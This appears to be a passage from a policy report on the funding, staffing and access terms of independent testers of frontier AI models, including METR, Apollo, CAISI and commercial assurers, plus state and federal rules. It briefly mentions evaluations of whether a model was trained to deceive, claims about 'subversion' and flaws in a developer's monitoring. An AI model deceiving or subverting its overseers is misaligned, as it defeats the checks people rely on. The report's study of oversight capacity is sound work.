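METR's staff hasn't grown to match. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing Business Insider, says it had about 35 employees before the August announcement. In late November METR's website listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. The six people at Anthropic are equivalent to more than a fifth of the technical staff. The most recent published estimate of Apollo's staff appears to be 15 to 20, which Brundage and his co-authors reported in January. If that still holds, the OpenAI pilot will occupy between 30 and 40 per cent of them.

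Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not money. METR advertised jobs paying up to $503,000 a year, while nobody listed in its 2024 tax filing earned more than about $275,000, including pay from related organisations. Twenty new people at the top advertised salary would cost about $10 million a year, so the $71 million could pay them for seven years.

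Money has helped with recruitment, though. Elizabeth Barnes wrote earlier, in her quick takes on the Effective Altruism Forum, that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Another testing organisation, the for-profit Vals AI, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. But it tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, which is easier to hire for than work on whether a model is hiding its intentions.

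### METR's independence from AI companies

METR takes no money from AI companies and says independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep its findings accurate. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Many of these employees hold shares in the companies, so a damaging report could cost them money.

The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier position. Barnes wrote in her quick takes that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. Transluce, which is also assessing OpenAI, still accepted employees' donations in 2025.

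Some donations from AI company employees may fall outside the rule. METR's supporters include funds that pool many people's donations, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR's wording clearly covers an employee who tells such a fund to support METR, but less clearly covers one who gives to the fund and lets its managers choose where the money goes.

Critics have other reasons for saying METR is too close to Anthropic. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and in 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that centre. The foundation's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman complains more generally about shared donors and board members.

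METR doesn't appear to have replied to the point about Anthropic specifically, but it has a general policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Barnes has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The 2022 grants are weak evidence of bias, since they went to METR's parent organisation before METR became independent. METR has also published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including the flaws in its monitoring. But when a personal connection is disclosed, readers still have to judge how much it matters, and most can't check the confidential evidence behind a report. A second evaluator with different donors would be a better check, but it would take more of the field's scarce staff.

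### The dispute over publication

In September, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", days after Amodei made a similar promise. But in mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had then used private talks to seek strict control over publication. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but here they can cover the evidence the public needs.

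OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The arrangement was different two months earlier. After the exercise in July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own.

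On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's terms the next day. In November OpenAI gave Apollo the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms therefore improved a good deal in three months, at least for the evaluators with the strongest reputations, but SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

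Developers have good reason for secrecy, since evaluators' security isn't perfect. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators also have test questions to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argue that effective outside evaluation depends on it.

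Apollo Research suggests that an outside evaluator can inspect sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This would work well for a simple claim, such as that a developer ran a particular test, but less well for one that experts could dispute. If Apollo concluded that training had rewarded deception, the records showing this might also reveal how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could then have the records removed from the published report, and readers would have to take Apollo's word for the conclusion.

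The rule on conversations with employees is harder to defend. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety check and left no written record. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's claim.

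### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several safety researchers say the November terms fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the four assessors have narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

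Access to Slack matters because evaluators don't always know what to ask for. An engineer might mention a strange result to a colleague months before anyone writes a report about it. An evaluator who could search those messages might find a problem they wouldn't have known to request documents about.

Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff is also restricted. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially would have good reason not to go to Apollo.

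OpenAI's recent dismissals make this worse. In the autumn it fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

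OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved and use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which doesn't say how assessments should work.

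Mowshowitz finds the claim about the accord plausible but still thinks OpenAI has missed Altman's target. He seems right. The access is deeper than most outside evaluators have had, and it may widen, since OpenAI calls this a first phase. But an ordinary employee can speak to colleagues without approval and read their messages. Apollo says a truly independent assessment needs the same access as an employee has, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. To its credit, OpenAI let Apollo describe the pilot's limits publicly, so outsiders can make these criticisms in detail.

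### Why more money doesn't secure access

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited access can hold back even a well-funded evaluator. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps in the data. A larger budget wouldn't have produced the transcripts sooner, because the researchers needed enough skill to see that something was missing and OpenAI had to agree to hand it over.

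Although METR took no payment from OpenAI, concern about future access also affected how it and Redwood wrote the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

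Donations give evaluators some bargaining power. METR can turn down an assessment with poor terms because it doesn't need the fee, while a small firm that needs the fee to pay salaries might accept. But if METR refuses, it gets no access, and the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had run informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements guaranteeing access. People at METR have described developers' reluctance to share information as a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity.

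METR now has formal terms at Anthropic, but it got them in the months after the Hugging Face attack, when developers were under intense public pressure. Apollo argues that outside evaluators can build rare expertise and spread it across several developers only if assessments of training become normal practice. For now, each developer decides separately whether to allow them. After Apollo's four-month pilot, OpenAI can widen Apollo's access, repeat the pilot or end the arrangement.

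## The figures compared: how many people and how much money

Across the seven cases, the cost of independent testing ranges from about $300,000 for one light audit to $400 million a year for a single partnership. Much of this range comes from mixing three kinds of figure: what an author thinks testing needs, what a funder has promised, and what an organisation spends. The table below lists them separately and converts pounds to dollars at the October 2026 rate.

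It also includes FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tests models for manipulation. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), donors committed more than $30 million to the nonprofit in 2025, and it planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. The money also pays for a policy research team, workshops and more than 20 fellows a year, so only part of it funds testing.

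| Case | What the figure covers | Date | Money a year | Staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | A public body's testing and oversight | 2024 | No estimate | About 160–720 | Need |
| IFP's full-size CAISI | US testing, standards and monitoring | 2026 | $84 million | About 165–185 | Need |
| CAISI now | The same work on a smaller scale | 2026 | $10–15 million | About 33, inferred | Actual |
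| Britain's AI Security Institute | Testing and research | 2026 | About $89 million | Over 100 technical | Actual |
| British assurance firms | Mostly business AI | 2024 | $1.36 billion of value added | 12,572 | Actual |
| Brundage and co-authors | One audit of a frontier developer | 2026 | $300,000 to over $1 million per audit | 8–26 person-months or more | Need |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | One developer's contribution | 2025 | $10–50 million | No estimate | Proposal |
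| Anthropic and Accenture | Evaluation, perhaps wider safety work | 2026 | $400 million, before any overlap | Unpublished | Pledge |
| METR | Testing and research | 2024 money, 2026 staff | $8.2 million | Under 50 | Actual |
| METR's new donors | The same | 2026 | Unknown share of $71 million | – | Pledge |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | 2026 | Unpublished | 6 for four months | Pledge |
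| FAR.AI | Research, workshops and fellowships | 2025 | Unknown share of $30 million | 15, rising to over 30 | Pledge |

Adding up a column would count some people and money more than once. Stein and colleagues estimated the staff needed for public testing of frontier models, and so did IFP, whose estimate includes about 33 posts that CAISI's present staff would fill. The AI Safety Fund, the developers' own grant programme, is one of FAR.AI's donors, so its grants to FAR.AI would appear in both totals. Faculty, a British company, may be among the 524 firms DSIT counted.

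Only the counts of people already working in separate organisations are fairly safe to add. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, CAISI about 33 people, METR fewer than 50 according to CNBC, and Apollo 15 to 20. FAR.AI had 15 researchers before its expansion. That makes roughly 200 people, not counting SecureBio, Transluce, Faculty or the other commercial firms. This total fits the estimate by Brundage and his co-authors that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed a few hundred people.

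### What the rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose combined revenue with their affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

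The audit is narrower than a test of a model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't specify how many assessments are needed or how thorough they must be. An auditor could probably do much of the job with documents and interviews, without virologists or a model with its safeguards removed.

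The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's business selling Claude products would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. Auditors get the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which would add hours to an audit.

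A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine could exceed the price of an AAL-1 audit, though neither sum would matter much to a company the size of OpenAI. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory, so some of the work could begin in 2027.

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An early draft gave developers an incentive to use these bodies, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model hurt someone, a court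 would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The summary of the final law doesn't include this presumption.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of its reporting and independence rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the field, but they have few specialists in frontier AI. The register could give officials their first count of people offering AI audits in California.

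Companies that sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promise to use outside evaluators, but the accord does not legally require them to. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to UA.News. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of protection: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A signatory could arguably keep its promise with one evaluator and one short assessment.

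On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposed federal law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The risk assessments would also cover models that a developer trains or uses only internally, which could add a lot of work because developers keep many models they never release.

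Amodei also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Evaluators could test the model during that wait. A deep assessment lasting ten weeks would fit within 90 days but not 60. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

Congress may never pass such a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety bills whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes, Common Dreams (2026) reports. Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn. Under it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Federal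 reviews could then replace the Illinois audits. Amodei now wants states to be free to set stricter rules, in which case developers might need both the federal reviews and the Illinois audits.

### Counting the assessments

The Illinois act does not list the developers it covers. The six signatories of the Accord are the most likely to qualify, and Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, would be the seventh. Some of the seven may not have trained a model above the threshold, and Amazon or a foreign developer could also qualify.

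| Rule or proposal | Developers covered | Outside assessments a year | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, from 2028 | About 7 | About 7 | 5–15 |
| California's two laws | None | None | None |
| White House Accord | 6 | No set number; 6 if yearly | 4–13 |
| Mandatory testing of models, illustrative | 7 | 28 | 110–1,000 |

The first and third rows use Brundage and his co-authors' prices for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, each of which would pay for 8 to 26 person-months of work. The last row assumes that each developer has four models a year to test, two of them internal, and that a full evaluation takes 47 to 430 person-months, the range given by Stein and colleagues' experts. The rows overlap because a signatory could use the same auditor for Illinois and the Accord.

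By this count, the audits that American law already requires would keep at most about 15 people busy, fewer than METR employs. Mandatory testing of every model could require more people than the whole field has. The number of developers matters much less than whether the law requires a yearly check on each company or a full evaluation of every model.

Even a mandatory test may not happen if the tester has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations.

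### Calculation 1: the Anthropic and Accenture investment

The first calculation turns the largest pledge into people, at an assumed cost of $500,000 to $1 million per person per year.

$2 billion ÷ 5 years = $400 million a year

$400 million ÷ $1 million = 400 people

$400 million ÷ $500,000 = 800 people

This estimate assumes that the two companies' money doesn't overlap and that all of it pays for testers and their overheads. If both contributions consisted entirely of Anthropic's fees to Accenture, the money would pay for 200 to 400 people. In a slow first year, with $50 million from each company, it would pay for 100 to 200 people, or half that if the contributions overlapped completely.

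### Calculation 2: four teams at each developer

The second calculation starts from the work to be done. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, which has signed agreements with four organisations. The calculation assumes that each of the Accord's six signatories would take four teams of six.

4 teams × 6 people × 6 developers = 144 people

At $500,000 to $1 million each, the 144 people would cost $72 million to $144 million a year. They would also need support staff. METR's website lists six operations staff for 27 technical staff, and the same ratio would add about 32 people.

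The result depends on how long the teams stay. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and if every team stayed that long, the 144 people would supply only 48 full-time equivalents in a year. But a single question can take that long. METR researchers spent "the last few months" investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to a colleague quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Four permanent teams at each developer might therefore cover only a handful of such questions a year.

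Giving every signatory four teams is a simplification, because Nvidia may not need as many evaluators as OpenAI. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had four teams each and the other three signatories had one each, the total would be 90.

### Calculation 3: a levy on capital expenditure

The third calculation applies Koivula and Tlaie's suggested rate to the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. The Financial Times put the total at about $725 billion after the companies reported their first-quarter results.

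0.0005 × $725 billion = about $363 million a year

The levy would pay for 363 to 725 people. This is an upper figure for these four companies, because some of their spending goes on data centres and warehouses for work unrelated to general-purpose AI. The levy would raise about $181 million if half of the spending counted, and about $91 million if a quarter did, which is still more than IFP wants for CAISI.

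The four companies are also a poor match for the developers that need testing, because they don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Nvidia. If the fund also charged developers for the computing power they rent, it could collect twice for the same data centre, once from the company that built it and once from the developer renting it.

The three results are alternatives, so they shouldn't be added together. Accenture's evaluators could fill some of the 144 embedded posts, and a levy could pay their salaries.

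### What one tester costs

Evaluators' own accounts allow a rough check on the assumed cost of $500,000 to $1 million per person. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. Its average headcount that year isn't clear, but if it was 27, each person cost about $300,000. IFP's budget for CAISI works out at about $457,000 per person. Britain's AI Security Institute spends up to $890,000 for each of its technical staff, though that includes managers, grants and computing.

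| Cost per person | Basis | People from Calculation 1 | Annual cost of Calculation 2 | People from Calculation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | METR's 2024 spending | 1,333 | $43 million | 1,208 |
| $457,000 | IFP's budget for CAISI | 875 | $66 million | 793 |
| $500,000 | Lower assumption | 800 | $72 million | 725 |
| $890,000 | British institute, technical staff only | 449 | $128 million | 407 |
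| $1 million | Upper assumption | 400 | $144 million | 363 |

The results vary by a factor of more than three depending on the cost per person. METR's old figure is probably too low for new hires, because it leaves out the computing power that METR gets free and pay has risen since. Even without overheads, a skilled researcher costs nearly as much as that figure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumes $150 an hour for such work in one of its studies, which comes to $270,000 for 1,800 hours.

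METR now advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Pay made up about half of its spending in 2024, so at that ratio an employee on the top salary would cost about $1 million a year in total. The original range of $500,000 to $1 million therefore looks reasonable for experienced technical staff. A team with many junior staff and document reviewers would cost less per person.

### Scarce specialists and developers' pay

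Dividing a budget by an average cost treats virologists and engineers as interchangeable, which they aren't. METR's chief executive worries that the number of people able to evaluate frontier systems isn't growing fast enough, according to Business Standard.

This shortage could go unnoticed under the Illinois act. An auditor qualifies partly by having employed or contracted with people who know frontier safety, so seven auditors could all hire the same few specialists. Each audit would look fully staffed, but the specialists would have less time for each one.

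AI developers compete for the same people and can pay more. Median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). Testing needs biologists and computer scientists more, and those in universities may face a similar choice between academic pay and higher pay at a developer.

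Developers' own safety work adds to the competition for specialists. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. That is more than twice METR's staff. The move may make Anthropic's models safer, but it may also make Anthropic less willing to let such people go. If testing budgets grow faster than the number of specialists, much of the new money will go into higher pay.

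Hashim also points out that access draws experts into the companies, since they can't see the most important work from outside. Embedded evaluation could help, because a researcher who wants to study unreleased models could do so at METR without joining Anthropic. METR would still have to offer a salary they would accept.

### Training time

A few organisations have grown quickly. CNBC reports that Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But when an organisation grows by hiring other evaluators' staff, the total number of people in the field stays the same.

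If the whole field instead doubled each year by taking on newcomers, the roughly 200 people counted earlier would become 400 after one year, 800 after two and 1,600 after three. Adding the 400 to 800 people from the first calculation would then take between one and a half and two and a half years. This is optimistic, because each newcomer needs supervision. If supervising one newcomer took a quarter of an experienced tester's time, training 144 would take the equivalent of 36 experienced testers working full time, nearly a fifth of those now at work.

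New organisations can start testing sooner if they use existing tools. RAND and METR planned to share the methods and tools from their joint project, partly to make it easier for new organisations to enter the field. But staff need longer to learn how to design a new test, or to notice that a developer has handed over incomplete records, than to learn how to run a finished test.

### Computing power

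None of the three calculations includes a separate sum for computing. The Decoder describes a METR study in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. An evaluator who ran 20 tasks of that size five times each would spend up to $1 million testing one model.

At that rate, computing for the 28 assessments in the illustrative plan would cost $28 million a year, or 7 per cent of the $400 million in the first calculation. If the tasks needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $280 million, and the remaining $120 million would pay for only 120 to 240 people. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest that evaluators can't assume the smaller amount of computing will be enough. If developers provided computing for free, as OpenAI will for Apollo, more of the money would be left for staff.

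### How far automation could reduce the staff

AI could do some of the testing work. METR's study also measured what it calls the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI gives better value for money than a human researcher. The estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The highest would pay for 22 hours of a person's time at METR's rate.

On that evidence, evaluators could hand small, well-defined jobs to AI but would still need people for work that takes weeks. But the study covered only one research task, and building safety tests may be easier or harder to automate. METR also tested models that developers have since surpassed, and The Decoder notes that the newest models could produce different results.

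Automated work still needs checking. In the study, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. An evaluator that skipped this verification would have saved money but published a wrong result.

The same technology also increases the need for testing. According to Mowshowitz, METR found in its investigation at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Faster progress would bring more models to test and make existing tests obsolete sooner.

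The effect on staffing depends on which change is larger:

testers needed = assessments a year × person-months per assessment ÷ 12

The illustrative plan needs about 110 people to carry out 28 assessments of 47 person-months each. If automation halved the work per assessment and the number of models stayed the same, 55 people would be enough. If developers also produced twice as many models, the plan would need 110 people again.

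## Whether commercially funded testing can meet safety needs

The illustrative plan calls for 110 testers, which is more than half of the roughly 200 people counted at independent evaluators. Commercial firms could supply more, because they can raise money from investors and hire without waiting for a legislature. But clients decide what these firms test, and clients have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people.

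### The case for commercial money

Commercial evaluators can grow quickly. Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in 2026 and claims its revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Braintrust, which makes tools for monitoring and evaluating AI products, raised $80 million in a single round in February (Axios, 2026), more than the $71 million METR's donors committed over six months.

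Large accounting firms can also bring established methods for planning an audit, documenting the evidence, reviewing each other's work and signing an opinion. By June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). KPMG announced its own services that September (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). EY has 130,000 people in assurance (The Paypers, *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice*). One in a thousand of them would be 130 people, though few would already have the skills to test a frontier model.

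A firm with many clients can spread the cost of a test among them. If a benchmark costs $500,000 to build and 50 clients use it, each needs to pay only $10,000. Such a firm is also less exposed than a nonprofit to a change in donors' interests. METR depends almost entirely on donations, while a firm with 100 equal clients loses 1 per cent of its income when one leaves. However, investors expect a return, so a commercial firm may drop frontier testing if other work pays better.

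### What the commercial firms test

Most of the Big Four's new services examine how organisations manage the AI they use. PwC UK (2025) offers formal assurance of clients' controls over their AI systems, under international auditing standards. It also tests AI tools for accuracy and fairness, but classes that as advisory work. PwC Canada (2026) certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. EY's services cover governance, risk management and controls. Deloitte (2026) combines assurance with advice, including on clients' AI strategy. KPMG's services include monitoring how AI agents behave, which is closer to testing.

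An audit of controls might show that a bank recorded who approved its loan model and that someone reviews complaints about it. The bank could pass even if the AI model that the loan model was built on could help someone make a weapon.

EY's Pragasen Morgan told Kissin in 2025 that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance of an AI model. Models change over time and don't always respond the same way, and an audit firm could face large claims if a product it had approved went wrong. Auditing controls rather than the model itself largely avoids both problems, which may be why the firms started there.

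The Big Four's job advertisements don't suggest that they are hiring many frontier testers either. Jobs requiring AI skills made up almost 7 per cent of their advertisements in English-speaking countries in 2025, up from less than 2 per cent in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026). But most of the jobs that called for experience of both auditing and AI involved building tools for the firms' own audits.

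Vals tests models more directly. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe tests of whether a model can do legal research, analyse financial documents or build a working application. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that led Vals' August funding round, so they have an interest in praising the company. Still, in May Vals replaced a finance test that no longer separated the models well with a harder one, and frontier testing needs this kind of updating too. Vals' customers have a reason to pay for new tests because they want to know which product to buy, but that doesn't give a law firm choosing a research assistant a reason to test how much the model knows about viruses.

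Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, is an exception. Developers name it as an evaluator in 11 recent reports on frontier models, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. So commercial firms can test frontier models when developers want it. Security testing is easier to sell than biology testing, because a model that attackers can manipulate is a problem for the developer's paying customers as well as for the public.

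### Why buyers undervalue tests for severe risks

An example with invented figures shows why demand for the two kinds of testing can differ so much. Suppose a bank and a frontier developer are each considering a test that would halve the chance of a failure over the next year. A failure of the bank's system would cost the bank $20 million. A failure of the developer's model would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $2 billion.

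| | Bank's customer service system | Frontier model misused for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure without the test | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Total harm from a failure | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Buyer's share of the harm | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected harm the test prevents | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected saving for the buyer | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the test | $300,000 | $5 million |
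| Buyer's gain or loss from testing | $700,000 gain | $4 million loss |

The bank buys its test, but the developer doesn't buy the one that would do far more good. The developer would break even on the test only if it expected to pay $10 billion after a disaster.

Real developers have other reasons to test. A disaster could drive away customers, staff and political supporters, and a good report from an outsider may reassure them. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and OpenAI is supplying computing power for Apollo's. In the example, the developer would buy the test only if these other reasons were worth at least $4 million to it. Their value also changes with public attention. Many of the 2026 promises came after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer that tests because of public attention may test less when that attention fades.

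### Regulation, liability and insurance

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says that demand for independent assurance comes from regulation, legal liability or market expectations. The nonprofit, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, found that this demand doesn't yet reflect the value of assurance.

*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) lists the report's five explanations. Many organisations don't know what can go wrong with AI, and many don't know that independent assurers exist. Others are waiting for regulation to settle, worry about exposing their models, or rely on their own experts. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in greater demand. The explanations are plausible for a bank or a hospital, but they leave out the problem in the example, where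 a developer could decline the $5 million test even if none of the five applied.

People who work on assurance seem to doubt that the market will correct itself. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52 per cent of attendees at a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026 named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. Asked which actions were most promising, 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41 per cent chose more transparency, such as incident reporting, while fewer chose insurance. Some respondents would gain from a law requiring their services, so the poll is weak evidence that legislation would work. Assurers also reported that clients request monitoring after release less than any other service, even though an AI agent's mistakes may appear only once people use it.

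Insurers could create demand for independent assessments by charging less to cover systems that have passed one. This should work best for common, modest losses, because insurers can learn from past claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a new policy for small businesses that covers water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance will mainly cover legal liability and won't suit every kind of AI risk.

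Insurance is poorly suited to funding tests for catastrophic risk because policies limit payouts. If an insurer covered the developer in the example for up to $100 million, halving the chance of disaster would save the insurer only $50,000 a year on average, so it couldn't offer a discount large enough to justify a $5 million test. Insurers may also accept a cheap certificate in place of a careful assessment. In a LawAI blog post, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company says verification could become a box-ticking exercise.

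### How client payments can bias an audit

An auditor can favour a client without lying, by looking at fewer records, accepting a weak explanation or describing a serious problem in mild language. Any of these may help it win the next contract.

Koivula and Tlaie write that Arthur Andersen, which earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. One scandal can't show how common the problem is. They also write that empirical research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards the results managers want, but they don't say how large it is. The Gujarat pollution trial found a large improvement when factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors, although it changed several other things at once.

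Britain's audit regulator fined the Big Four accounting firms more than £154 million over five years, before discounts, according to City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*. Most of the large fines concerned audits of businesses that collapsed, including the construction company Carillion. The fines show that serious audit failures continue even in a regulated profession, but they don't show whether the auditors wanted to please a client or were careless. Regulators also tend to look hardest at audits of failed companies, so the cases they punish aren't typical.

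Credit rating agencies are a similar cautionary example. Li and colleagues compare Vals with Moody's and S&P, which rate bonds for investors. Bond issuers pay for most of those ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Financial auditors work under detailed standards and legal duties. An auditor whose client wants to hide a debt can point to the rule that requires disclosing it, while an AI evaluator who thinks a safeguard is too weak often has only professional judgement to rely on. In the United States, a public board also inspects the six largest audit firms every year and publishes the results, which improved in 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way. Partnership on AI recommends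 that evaluators' professional associations investigate complaints and expel members where appropriate.

The law also gives financial auditors some bargaining power, because listed companies must have an audit. American AI developers don't need one until the Illinois law takes effect in 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Enron's audit failed even though its auditor was bound by professional standards and legal duties. AI evaluators who depend on a client's fees have fewer protections, so they may face more pressure than the accounting evidence suggests.

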